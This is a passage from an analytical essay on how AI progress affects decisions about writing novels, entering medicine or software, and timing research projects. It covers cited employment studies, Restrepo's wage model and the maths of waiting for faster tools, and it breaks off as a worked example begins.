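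People may also forgive deception more readily than they expect. James Frey's memoir *A Million Little Pieces* sold millions of copies before readers learned in 2006 that Frey had invented parts of it. The publisher offered refunds, and fewer than 2,000 readers claimed one. Claiming took some effort, and many buyers had presumably enjoyed the book anyway.

Readers who want human books still have to find them. The romance novelist Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 names, says that Amazon's algorithm "favours those who can produce a new book at least once a month", according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). An author working without help can hardly keep up that pace. Rich authors could already do it by hiring ghostwriters, so AI has mainly let more authors afford to publish that often.

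Younger readers may care less who wrote a book, but this is mostly a guess. Abel and Johnson found that the label's effect didn't vary significantly with age, but their participants were adults with an average age of 45. Nobody yet knows what people who learned to read with chatbots around will want at 30.

### Painting after photography

Painting survived the camera, as optimists often point out, but some painters lost their living. Before the first practical photographic process became public in 1839, families who wanted a likeness small enough to carry bought a painted miniature. London's Royal Academy exhibited about 300 miniatures in 1830 and only about 30 in 1870. The German critic Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that photography's real victim was the portrait miniature, not landscape painting. Many miniaturists kept their customers by becoming photographers, but they had to give up their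 craft.

Other painters moved towards things that early cameras did badly. The Impressionists painted colour and passing light when photographs were black and white and needed long exposures. Photography was only one influence on them, but it had certainly made exact likeness less impressive. By this analogy, AI would first replace routine commercial work such as stock illustration and formula romance, while more personal work would develop in new directions.

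Novelists have more reason to worry about AI than painters had to worry about photography. Buyers who wanted a painting could tell it from a photograph at a glance, but an AI novel looks exactly like a human one. Painters could also turn to work that cameras couldn't do for decades, whereas a model can be fine-tuned on a writer's published work quickly and cheaply. And because cameras needed operators, miniaturists who lost work could become photographers. Software that writes whole books from a premise will need far fewer operators.

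The market for handmade goods may be a closer parallel. Abel and Johnson note that some buyers pay extra for handmade goods even when the machine-made version works just as well, and they compare this with the Arts and Crafts movement, which revived handwork in reaction to factories. Many handmade goods also look like factory-made ones. But this kind of market is small, and most people buy factory-made plates.

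### Starting a novel in 2027

A first novel was already a poor way to earn an income before AI. If the book takes 2,000 hours over four years and earns $10,000, the author makes $5 an hour, and a 30% fall in earnings would reduce that to $3.50. Few people who would write for $5 an hour do it for the money, so AI changes the decision mainly for those who had a realistic chance of making a living. Many of them self-publish romance or thriller series, the part of the market where human books have been losing ground. They would be unwise to give up a salary now because of what such books earned in 2023. A writer with a contract from a traditional publisher has more protection, because the publisher pays the advance whether or not the book sells.

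A novelist who mainly wants readers doesn't need most of the market. Three hundred people who know the author from readings, a newsletter or the town where the story is set don't need a label to know that a person wrote it. Building such a readership also takes years, so there is a case for starting before the manuscript is finished. The short-window argument has some force here, since strangers will probably find it harder in 2031 than in 2027 to believe that an unknown author wrote a book without AI. A writer could publish a few stories early and still spend four years on the novel.

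Someone who writes for its own sake is in nearly the same position as an amateur pianist. An AI might be able to write a novel overnight from an outline, but many novelists couldn't supply the outline, because they only find out what the book is about after several drafts. The AI's novel would be different from the one they would have written.

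## Whether a paid career will last

A novelist can write in the evenings and earn a living some other way, but most doctors and engineers earn their living from the work they spent years training for. Someone who enters medical school in 2027 needs hospitals to keep employing doctors well into the 2040s, and that depends on costs and laws as well as on what AI can do.

### When a long training stops paying

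Training has a financial return if it raises a person's later earnings by more than it costs, including the pay they give up while studying. The table gives illustrative figures for two people who start in autumn 2027.

| | Medicine | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Years of training | 10 | 4 |
| Fees and lost pay | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra pay per year afterwards | $125,000 | $40,000 |
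| Year the extra pay covers the cost | 2041 | 2036 |
| The same, with 5% interest | 2043 | 2038 |

On these figures, the medical training would lose money only if the extra pay disappeared within about six years of qualifying. Even if an AI diagnosed better than a doctor, that would happen only if hospitals also found it cheaper after paying for supervision and insurance, the law let it treat people, and patients accepted it. If the extra pay were only half as large from the start, it would still cover the cost of the training in about 14 years, less than half of a normal career.

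The return also depends on what the person would have done instead. Suppose AI cuts a doctor's annual pay from $250,000 to $200,000, and pay in the office job the doctor would otherwise have taken from $125,000 to $60,000. The doctor earns less than before, but the gap between the two jobs grows from $125,000 to $140,000 a year.

The software engineer recovers the cost sooner, which is an advantage if AI is coming fast. But programming doesn't legally require a licence, and the table assumes that the graduate finds a job immediately. Each year spent looking for one delays recovering the cost by at least a year.

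### Comparative advantage and its limit

Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI does every task better, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a fixed amount of computing power running a good AI model can produce 100 proofs or give 50 lessons in a day, while a person can produce one proof or give two lessons. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to give a lesson it could produce two proofs, whereas the person could produce only half a proof in the time they take to give one.

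So the person should teach. If the AI then spends the whole day on proofs, the two together produce 100 proofs and two lessons. If the person works on a proof instead and the AI gives the two lessons, they produce 97 proofs and two lessons. They lose three proofs this way, even though the AI is 25 times better at teaching than the person.

This shows that the person has something useful to do, but not that they can earn a living from it. The AI can provide the same two lessons in one twenty-fifth of a day. If the AI unit rents for $1,000 a day, the lessons cost $40, and a customer who cares only about the lessons won't pay a person more than that. The table shows how this limit changes.

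| Situation | Daily rent of an AI unit | Lessons it can give | Most a person can earn for two lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1,000 | 50 | $40 |
| Computing power gets ten times cheaper | $100 | 50 | $4 |
| Other uses of AI drive the rent up | $5,000 | 50 | $200 |
| The AI becomes twice as good at teaching | $1,000 | 100 | $20 |

The person should teach in all four cases, but a teaching degree would be a terrible investment at $4 a day.

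### Restrepo's model of wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle if AGI arrived and computing power kept growing. He uses a demanding definition of AGI, in which enough computing power can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work*, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that the arts, hospitality, design and the work of judges may be supplementary, and perhaps academic economics too.

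Restrepo explains why AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that each should specialize. If AI produced only proofs and people gave only lessons, each new data centre would add proofs but not lessons. In an economy that needed both in order to grow, lessons would become so valuable that somebody would switch computers to teaching.

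From then on, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Restrepo writes the wage as *A* × CEU. *A* is the value of one unit of computing power, and CEU (*compute-equivalent units*) is the number of units needed to replace the person in the task where they are hardest to replace. For the teacher above, *A* is $1,000 a day and the CEU is 1/25, so the wage is $40 a day. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than this formula gives, because otherwise somebody would automate it. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

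More hopefully, workers as a group earn at least as much in Restrepo's model as they did before AGI. A representative group of them could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. The argument requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies could outbid the zone for land and energy, the argument might fail, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

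That result is about total wages, so it is little comfort to someone who has spent ten years learning one skill. Their prospects depend on what limits AI's progress. If the main constraint is computing power, AI takes over tasks gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. If the constraint is better algorithms, AI takes over tasks one at a time and without much warning. People who can do what AI still can't may then earn a large premium for a while, because everyone needs them, and lose it when AI can do the last of their tasks.

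Long training could therefore pay extremely well for several years and then suddenly stop earning a premium. Restrepo gives no dates, so a medical student can't use his model to predict whether the premium would end before or after 2043.

### What could keep wages up

Scarce computing power is one protection for paid careers. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, the computers could do the work of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, in a world of about eight billion people. Computing power would then be too valuable to use on most jobs. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain for a particular task, just as a phone can beat every chess grandmaster, and companies are building data centres quickly. The protection is strongest while computing power has more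 valuable uses than doing a person's job.

Customers who want a person don't compare the price with the AI's. If a family will pay $75 for an hour with a human piano teacher when an AI lesson costs $20, the $40 limit no longer applies. Restrepo doubts that this matters much in medicine. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Probably almost nobody would for a diagnosis. He also thinks that enough computing power could make up for any lack of human touch, but this is less convincing when people want a human's company, as when a nurse sits with a dying patient. The experiments on fiction also found that people who say they prefer human work don't always pay for it.

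Licensing protects wages more directly, because it forbids the cheaper alternative. If only a doctor may prescribe a drug, the doctor can charge more than an AI would for the same decision. Radiologists were still in demand long after Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, partly for legal reasons. But legislators can change the rules. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025 would allow AI to prescribe drugs if the state and the federal drug regulator approved.

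Liability has a similar effect, since somebody has to answer for a treatment that goes wrong. A doctor who signs off on an AI's recommendation is paid partly for taking responsibility. This protects doctors' pay more than the number of jobs, because one doctor might sign off on treatment for five times as many patients. The protection would also weaken if AI companies accepted liability themselves and insurers learned to price the risk.

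Software engineers have little of this protection. Few users care whether a person wrote their banking app, and most programming needs no licence. An engineer who certifies aircraft or pacemaker software is closer to the doctor's position.

### Young workers since 2022

The most detailed evidence about jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could plausibly do, then measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

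They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the others, there would now be 110 of them in those jobs for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, or 19% fewer. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

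Firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young people already in those jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Base pay hardly changed, so a graduate who looked only at salaries would have missed the drop in hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall. Employment in exposed occupations had already moved differently from employment in other occupations during the pandemic, though by November 2022 it was roughly back to its starting point. Education casts more doubt on AI as the cause. In a regression on firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed. Allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the gap to nine points, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to eight, which could be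 due to chance.

That adjustment may hide part of AI's effect instead of correcting for something else. AI may be best at replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is the kind graduates bring to a first job. Experienced workers also know things they learned only by doing the work. If so, a long formal education protects people less than its length suggests, at least until they have practical experience.

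Data on how people use AI provides some support for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about ten points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much people handed over. The association shrank steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people worked with the AI more. A general slump in graduate hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

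Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for AI's effect by comparing firms that use it with firms that don't. They used the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Junior employment fell sharply at adopters compared with other firms, while senior employment barely changed. Slower hiring again explained the drop. Early adopters may differ from other firms in other ways, though. For example, they may already have planned to hire fewer juniors. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employer, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job*.

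In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily isn't clearly different from employment at other firms.

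The Canadian evidence is weaker. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed the occupation was to AI. Growth was slower for workers aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. It was also slower for people without a degree, which doesn't fit the idea that AI mainly replaces what graduates know. Mehdi and Frenette couldn't tell whether recent trends reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported that youth hiring had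 also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Firms in several countries are hiring fewer young people into office work, but nobody has established how much of this is due to AI. The cause matters because an ordinary hiring slump usually ends, whereas a decline caused by AI could grow. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) adds that it is too early to measure the total effect on employment, since firms' use of AI is still modest.

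### What software firms still need engineers for

Programmers have used AI more than almost any other profession, so their work shows what happens when one part of a job takes much less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer. The share that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously worse. But developers can split one change into two pull requests, and these developers knew their employer wanted more output, so the doubling may overstate how much more work they did.

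Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). On those figures, each release involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to release, but it also looks as if writing code was never the main thing holding software back. Someone also has to find out what users want, decide what to build, check that it works with everything else and persuade people to use it.

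In Restrepo's terms, these tasks are now the bottleneck, and engineers who do them well should be worth more until AI can do them too. A student who chooses software engineering because they want to write code is therefore training for the part of the job that AI already does cheaply.

Cheaper code could increase or reduce the number of engineering jobs. If AI doubles each engineer's output and the price of software halves, employment rises only if customers buy more than twice as much software. The weak response in downloads suggests that demand for consumer software isn't growing nearly that fast, though companies also commission a lot of software that download counts don't include.

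In Canada, employment in coding-intensive professions grew between late 2022 and late 2025, according to redim.ca's summary of Mehdi and Frenette's study. The gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coding professionals under 30 stagnated.

### Cowen's and Amodei's forecasts

Tyler Cowen thinks people will have plenty of paid work for a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) rejects the prediction of mass unemployment, partly because of comparative advantage and partly because institutions take time to change. Americans took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. He expects it to take less time with AI, but far more than a year or two, because people are involved at every step and they are slow.

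Much of the world's information isn't in a form that AI can use, and he thinks collecting it could become the largest sector after health care. He also thinks more people would run experiments or take part in them, since regulators would probably insist on testing drugs on humans even when they trusted an AI's simulation. Others would help foreign countries adopt AI in ways their people accept. A doctoral student who knows how to run a clinical study could do well in such an economy, even if AI designed the algorithms.

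Cowen is gloomier about careers that depend on knowledge. He told an audience with many philosophers in it that the return to becoming an intellectual will fall, because AI already knows more than any of them. Newcomers can't count on people already caring what they think, as established names like his can, so he expects fewer intellectuals, each of them more important, with some supported by companies, patrons or spouses. He also expects trouble for people who go to excellent schools, follow the rules and end up in London law or finance. He thinks perhaps two-thirds of them will lose that path over 20 to 25 years, though he jokes that they will merely earn $300,000 in Houston instead.

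Cowen thinks the people who do best in any field, including dog training, will be those who immerse themselves in AI early, and that an 18-year-old who ignores it until 23 will be five years behind. This is plausible where early users win customers or a reputation that lasts. It is less plausible for skill with particular tools because, as Cowen himself complains, new models arrive every few months and people have to work everything out again.

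Dario Amodei expects a much faster change. In January 2026 he predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He also expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, and said slow adoption would keep the job losses from being larger.

Even on the slowest schedule in Amodei's forecast, which halves these jobs in five years, employment in them would have to fall by about 13% a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among exposed young workers fell 11% over more than three and a half years, or about 3% a year. The two groups aren't identical, and AI has improved enormously since 2022, but the decline would have to be about four times as fast for the forecast to come true.

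His record of predicting adoption is mixed. Early in 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months. Kahn found this largely true at Anthropic by January 2026, but in most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%. If other businesses lag Anthropic in a similar way on jobs, his jobs forecast would be too early but not necessarily wrong about the direction.

Cowen and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Both think AI will soon be extremely capable and that people will adopt it more slowly than they could. Half of all entry-level office jobs could also disappear without causing the mass unemployment that Cowen says won't happen, if young people found other work or older workers kept their jobs.

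### When a profession outlasts its entry-level jobs

An occupation can therefore survive, and even pay better, while becoming much harder to join. Juniors used to cover part of their wages by doing simple work, such as fixing small bugs or checking figures, while they learned the trade. If AI does that work, a firm gets little in return for training them, and they may leave for a competitor once trained. Each firm would rather hire experienced people whom another firm has trained.

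Firms can't all do that forever, because experienced people retire. A shortage would eventually raise their pay and give firms a reason to train juniors again, unless AI could do the senior work by then. But a 2031 graduate can't wait ten years for the shortage. In the earlier example, a software engineer who needs two years to find a first job covers the cost of the degree in 2038 instead of 2036, even without counting interest.

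Medicine differs because the junior job is part of the qualification. American states require new doctors to train in a hospital before they can practise alone, and the federal government helps to pay for many of the training places. A hospital that wants qualified doctors can't skip that stage, whereas a software company can stop hiring juniors at short notice. Universities have more freedom than hospitals to cut junior posts, and mathematicians already fear for the ones in their field, though nobody has figures yet.

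The student working on cancer algorithms, discussed earlier, estimated a 12% chance that employers would no longer want a person in the hoped-for job. That estimate left out the possibility that employers would still want people, but only experienced ones. If the student thinks there is a 20% chance of this, the chance of getting the job falls from 88% to about 70%. The student could improve that chance by spending part of the doctorate in a hospital, running studies with patients, so as to finish in 2032 with some of the experience employers would want.

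## Starting now, waiting or hurrying

AI that could overtake the cancer student's thesis would also speed up the student's own work. An analysis that takes a year in 2027 might take a month in 2031. So even someone whose project is clearly worth doing has to choose whether to start now, wait for better tools, or rush to finish before AI does the work.

### The waiting calculation

Astronomers faced a simpler version of this choice in the 1990s, when computers were getting faster every year. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take 40 months on a computer bought today, the astronomers could spend two years at the beach, then buy a faster computer and finish at about the same time. With a shorter break, they would finish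 sooner. For a 41-month calculation, waiting one year saves just over three months. The paper is partly a joke (according to a footnote, it took two days to write), but the mathematics is sound.

Let T be the number of years a task would take at today's speed, and d the number of years it takes for speed to double. After a wait of s years, work goes 2^(s/d) times as fast, so the total time is

s + T/2^(s/d)

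Waiting longer increases the first term and reduces the second. It is worthwhile as long as each extra month of waiting takes more than a month off the work. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this stops when the work would take d/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times. The best wait is therefore

s = d log₂(T ln 2 / d)

If a task needs ten years at today's speed and speed doubles every year and a half, the best plan is to wait 3.3 years and then work for 2.2, finishing after about 5.5 years. For a task shorter than 1.44 doubling times, the formula gives a negative waiting time, which means it is best to start at once. For the astronomers, that threshold was 26 months.

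Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to starships. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres per second would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, and faster ships would overtake it on the way. Kennedy called this an *incentive trap*, because a civilization that always expects a faster ship might never leave. But if speed doubles every century, the formula shows that the best time to leave is after about 640 years, when the journey would take about 145 years. These figures are close to Kennedy's, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Travellers who left 50 years after that would have a shorter journey but arrive later.

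The answer depends heavily on d. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) describes how the astrophysicist René Heller compared record speeds, from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe. By his figures, speed doubled about every 15 years. Using that rate in the formula reduces the best wait to about 140 years. The trend is questionable, since it mixes trains with rockets, and it can't continue beyond the speed of light. Once ships are fast enough, the remaining improvement is too small to be worth waiting for.

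### Tools that improve during the work

Waiting to start a five-year doctorate could save time only if the speed of the whole project doubled at least every three and a half years. If it doubled every two years, the student would finish soonest by waiting about 19 months, but that would save only about six months, with the doctorate done in four and a half years from now instead of five.

METR's time horizons double much faster than that, but a person's projects may not speed up at the same rate. Judging by the figures on software releases, a whole project can speed up much less than its fastest part.

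The formula also assumes that speed stays fixed once work begins. That was true for astronomers who bought one computer and kept it. But a student can switch to a better AI model the week it comes out and so work faster as the project goes on. If someone always uses the latest tools, a task started now takes d log₂(1 + T ln 2 / d) years. The table compares the possibilities for the ten-year task.

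| Plan | Years of work | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 10 | 10 years |
| Wait 3.3 years and keep the tools of that time | 2.2 | 5.5 years |
| Start now and always use the latest tools | 3.7 | 3.7 years |
| Wait 3.3 years, then always use the latest tools | 1.5 | 4.8 years |

A worker who can upgrade always finishes soonest by starting now. Waiting still saves labour, 2.2 years in this case, so it can make sense for someone with something better to do in the meantime.

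Most real projects fall between these cases, because people can replace some parts midway and not others. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the calculation to companies training large AI models. A company can add new chips during a run, but it largely fixes the training method at the start. Allowing for better chips, better methods and growing budgets, they found that the longest run that made sense was 6.5 months if the company couldn't add chips and 10.2 months if it could. They also thought that uncertainty about progress favours shorter runs.

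A doctoral student can replace the software at any time, but can't go back and enrol different patients. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for companies adopting AI. A company that installs a system now may benefit from only a fraction of later progress, and if that fraction is small, faster progress strengthens the case for waiting. A small trial can be better than installing or waiting, as long as what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the model leaves out competition between companies. The student could run a similar trial by testing existing AI on a hospital's scans for three months before choosing a method.

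The order of the work can matter more than the starting date. Suppose the doctorate consists of two years of following patients, which no tool can shorten, and an analysis that would take three years with today's tools but gets twice as fast every 18 months. If the student does the analysis first with today's tools, the project takes five years. If the student follows patients first and starts the analysis when the records are complete, the analysis takes 1.2 years and the whole project takes 3.2.

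### When waiting is a mistake

The calculation counts the years of work only as a drawback. The amateur pianist might learn Schubert's sonatas faster with an AI teacher in 2031, but would lose four years of playing by waiting until then.

Work also teaches people things they need later. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled a calculation that ran for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and would later have taken under two hours on a $400 home computer. Had the reader waited, they would have missed what they learned at the time from writing and testing the program. The same reader pointed out that if everybody waited for faster computers, nobody would buy the slower ones whose sales fund their development. One student's delay won't hold back AI, but a hospital that puts off collecting good records will have none for a better AI to analyse.

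*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research. It finds that delaying the pause is worthwhile only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier loses much of its value before people need it. A student's skill with a particular programming tool could go out of date in this way, but the ability to tell whether a scan shows a tumour probably won't.

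The decision is more complicated if the student wants to be first. The astronomers weren't competing with their computer, but an AI that could finish the student's thesis in a month could do the same for anyone else. The longer the student waits for the AI, the less the thesis will distinguish them from other people who can use it.

Progress may also slow. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on computer simulation, includes a version of the waiting calculation but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Kennedy likewise argued that it is irrational to wait out of fear that a journey will become redundant, since a change in growth might make an earlier departure better. In the ten-year example with fixed tools, someone who waits 3.3 years would still finish after eight years if tools improved at half the expected rate. If tools stopped improving immediately, they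 would finish after 13.3 years. Reviewing the decision every year would limit that loss.

Finally, completion time doesn't account for people who could use an early result. If an imperfect algorithm ready in 2029 would help 500 patients a year, holding it back until a better version is ready in 2032 would deprive 1,500 patients of that help.

### What researchers advise doing now

Several researchers have applied this reasoning to their own fields. The January 2025 post *You should delay engineering-heavy research*, written for people in AI safety, suggests assuming that coding time halves every year. A big project would then take a quarter of the coding time in two years, so the post recommends that researchers explain why it has to happen this year before they start.

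The post's author reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and decided that about half were badly timed. One described a contest to attack and defend chatbots that were soon out of date. Another was a 56-page paper on checking AI forecasters for consistency, written before those forecasters were good enough for this to be much use. A quick 15-page paper might have been better. A paper on stealing part of a commercial language model was well timed, because researchers should normally report a security flaw at once. The author would also do work now if it unblocks other researchers, informs current decisions or builds lasting skills.

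Sohl-Dickstein (2025), in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, warns against spending two years on work that would take three days if started two years later. He recommends targeted projects in large, fast collaborations, and admits that this discourages open-ended exploration, a result he finds "horrifying". He works at Anthropic, which sells the tools he wants people to use. His example implies that research speed doubles every three months. METR's time horizons have grown about that fast on the steepest estimate, but nobody has measured similar growth for whole research projects.

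The economist Isaiah Andrews wrote his advice for doctoral students. Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, considers three cases:

- AI does all intellectual work better than people, and new skills earn little.
- AI becomes excellent at what it now does fairly well, such as coding and proofs, but stays poor at other things, such as choosing problems.
- AI levels off slightly above its present abilities, which he finds implausible.

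He tells students who intend to finish their doctorates to plan for the last two cases, since nothing they learn now would be useful in the first. He says they should learn to use AI and check its output, and from the third year attend at least two applied research events a week to find out which problems people have. This is sensible advice on what to learn, but it doesn't settle whether to start a doctorate. It also overlooks the useful work students could finish before the first case arrives.

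In the essay *Which questions can't we punt*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author guess that AI will multiply the capacity for research on AI strategy a hundredfold in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. They therefore recommend concentrating on questions that need answers before then. They would postpone most of the others after a quick first attempt, in case AI never adds that capacity.

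A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* replied that the forecast is too uncertain to rule topics out. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do vastly more work on a question in time, human work on it now loses about half its expected value, and at 90% it loses about nine-tenths. Some topics are more than ten times as valuable as others, so a topic with a 90% chance may still be the best one to work on. Cotton-Barratt accepted the math but thought timely help from AI was more likely than the commenter did. By the same reasoning, if the student has an 80% chance of being overtaken, the discovery keeps about a fifth of its expected value, which may still be more than the alternatives offer.

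A researcher who postpones a question can also do some work on it now. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research plan can be useful, because it gives later AI systems a direction they would otherwise have to choose for themselves. The student could write down a good question about tumours now, explain why it matters, and leave most of the work until later.

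### The case for hurrying

Some rewards may exist only before AI overtakes a field. Sohl-Dickstein expects a period when the best people in a profession are "extremely in demand before demand drops to almost nothing". Restrepo's model allows for a similar temporary premium. Andrews mentions that some people, faced with the prospect of AI that outdoes everyone, give up on new skills and earn as much as they can now. That could suit an engineer with ten years' experience, but a student has few skills to sell yet.

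The short-window argument is also a reason to hurry, but working longer hours doesn't help much. Suppose the student works 50 hours a week instead of 40 and finishes the doctorate in four years instead of five. If the chance of being overtaken is 15% a year, the chance of finishing before that happens rises from 44% to 52%. This assumes the extra hours are as productive as the others, which is optimistic.

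Hurrying can also make the work worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out protein structures, using a public database that records how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated each project's potential from what scientists could have known at the start, then compared projects near the top with projects near the bottom. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. This pattern was weaker among federally funded teams who cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition caused at least part of it, though important proteins may also be harder to work out. Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971.

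Losing such a race does less harm than many scientists fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. Losing to AI could be worse, because the winner might publish hundreds of related results on the same day. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) accepts that AI studies may sometimes have to appear early because models change every few months, but argues that the field now favours speed too much over rigour.

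Long hours can damage health as well. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke than people who work 35 to 40. Most of the deaths they linked to long hours were among people over 60, so working long hours for a few years in one's twenties probably does less harm.

The harm to relationships is harder to measure, but some of it is permanent. A parent who misses a child's fourth year can't make up for it later, even if AI takes over the parent's job. If AI does end the need for most work, neglecting friends and family to hurry a paper would be a mistake, because they will matter at least as much as before and the paper may matter much less.

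### Making a project's value arrive early

Reordering a project can help more than working longer hours. Suppose all the value of a five-year doctorate arrives at the end, and AI has a 15% chance of overtaking the work each year. The student then gets 44% of that value on average. If a fifth of the value arrives at the end of each year instead, and each part keeps its value even if AI later overtakes the rest, the average rises to 63%. Splitting a project takes extra work, but in this example it would still be better than waiting for one result at the end even if it reduced the total value by almost 30%.

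A thesis on diagnostic algorithms might normally start with the algorithm and end with the hospital study. The table shows another order, in which each part is useful even if the student never completes the next.

| Period | Work | What exists if the student stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Test existing AI on one hospital's scans and begin following patients | A report on where the hospital's software fails |
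| 2028–29 | Have radiologists label the scans, then release them with patients' consent | A collection that others can use to train or test AI |
| 2029–31 | Design a better algorithm with the best tools of the time | An algorithm for other researchers to test |
| 2031–32 | Compare the algorithm's results with what happened to the patients | Evidence on whether it finds cancers earlier |

If a company releases a better algorithm in 2030, the student can skip most of the third part and test that algorithm in the fourth. The patients' records will be four years old by then, and no AI could have produced them faster. The student still gets the degree only at the end, but many universities accept a thesis made up of separate papers, so the early parts would count towards it.

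The slides for Sohl-Dickstein's talk similarly recommend small checkpoints and dealing with the riskiest parts early. This student's biggest risk may be that the hospital refuses access to its scans. Finding that out in November 2027 would be better than finding out after two years of designing an algorithm for the scans.

A book can work in the same way. Someone writing a history of a town's steelworks over four years could begin by interviewing the oldest workers, who may not be alive in 2031. The writer could put the first year's interviews in a public archive and publish a chapter on the 1980 strike as a long article in the second year. The town would then have both even if the book never appeared. The writer could leave the routine search of digitized newspapers until last, when AI will probably do it better.

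A novelist could try publishing four linked novellas, one a year, each with its own ending. This suits some stories much better than others. A novel that depends on a surprise in its last chapter would lose a lot if people read it in pieces, and the author couldn't change the opening after publishing it. Medical training is even harder to divide, because completing five years of a ten-year programme doesn't entitle anyone to practise alone.

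## Deciding about a particular project

The cancer student has estimated an 80% chance that AI will overtake the discovery and knows which reasons for the doctorate would still hold if it did. To decide whether to accept the place, the student also has to consider what they would do instead, because a doctorate that has lost most of its value could still be better than the alternative.

### The break-even probability

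Suppose the alternative is a job helping a hospital choose and install AI systems. The student scores both options out of 10. The scores here are illustrative.

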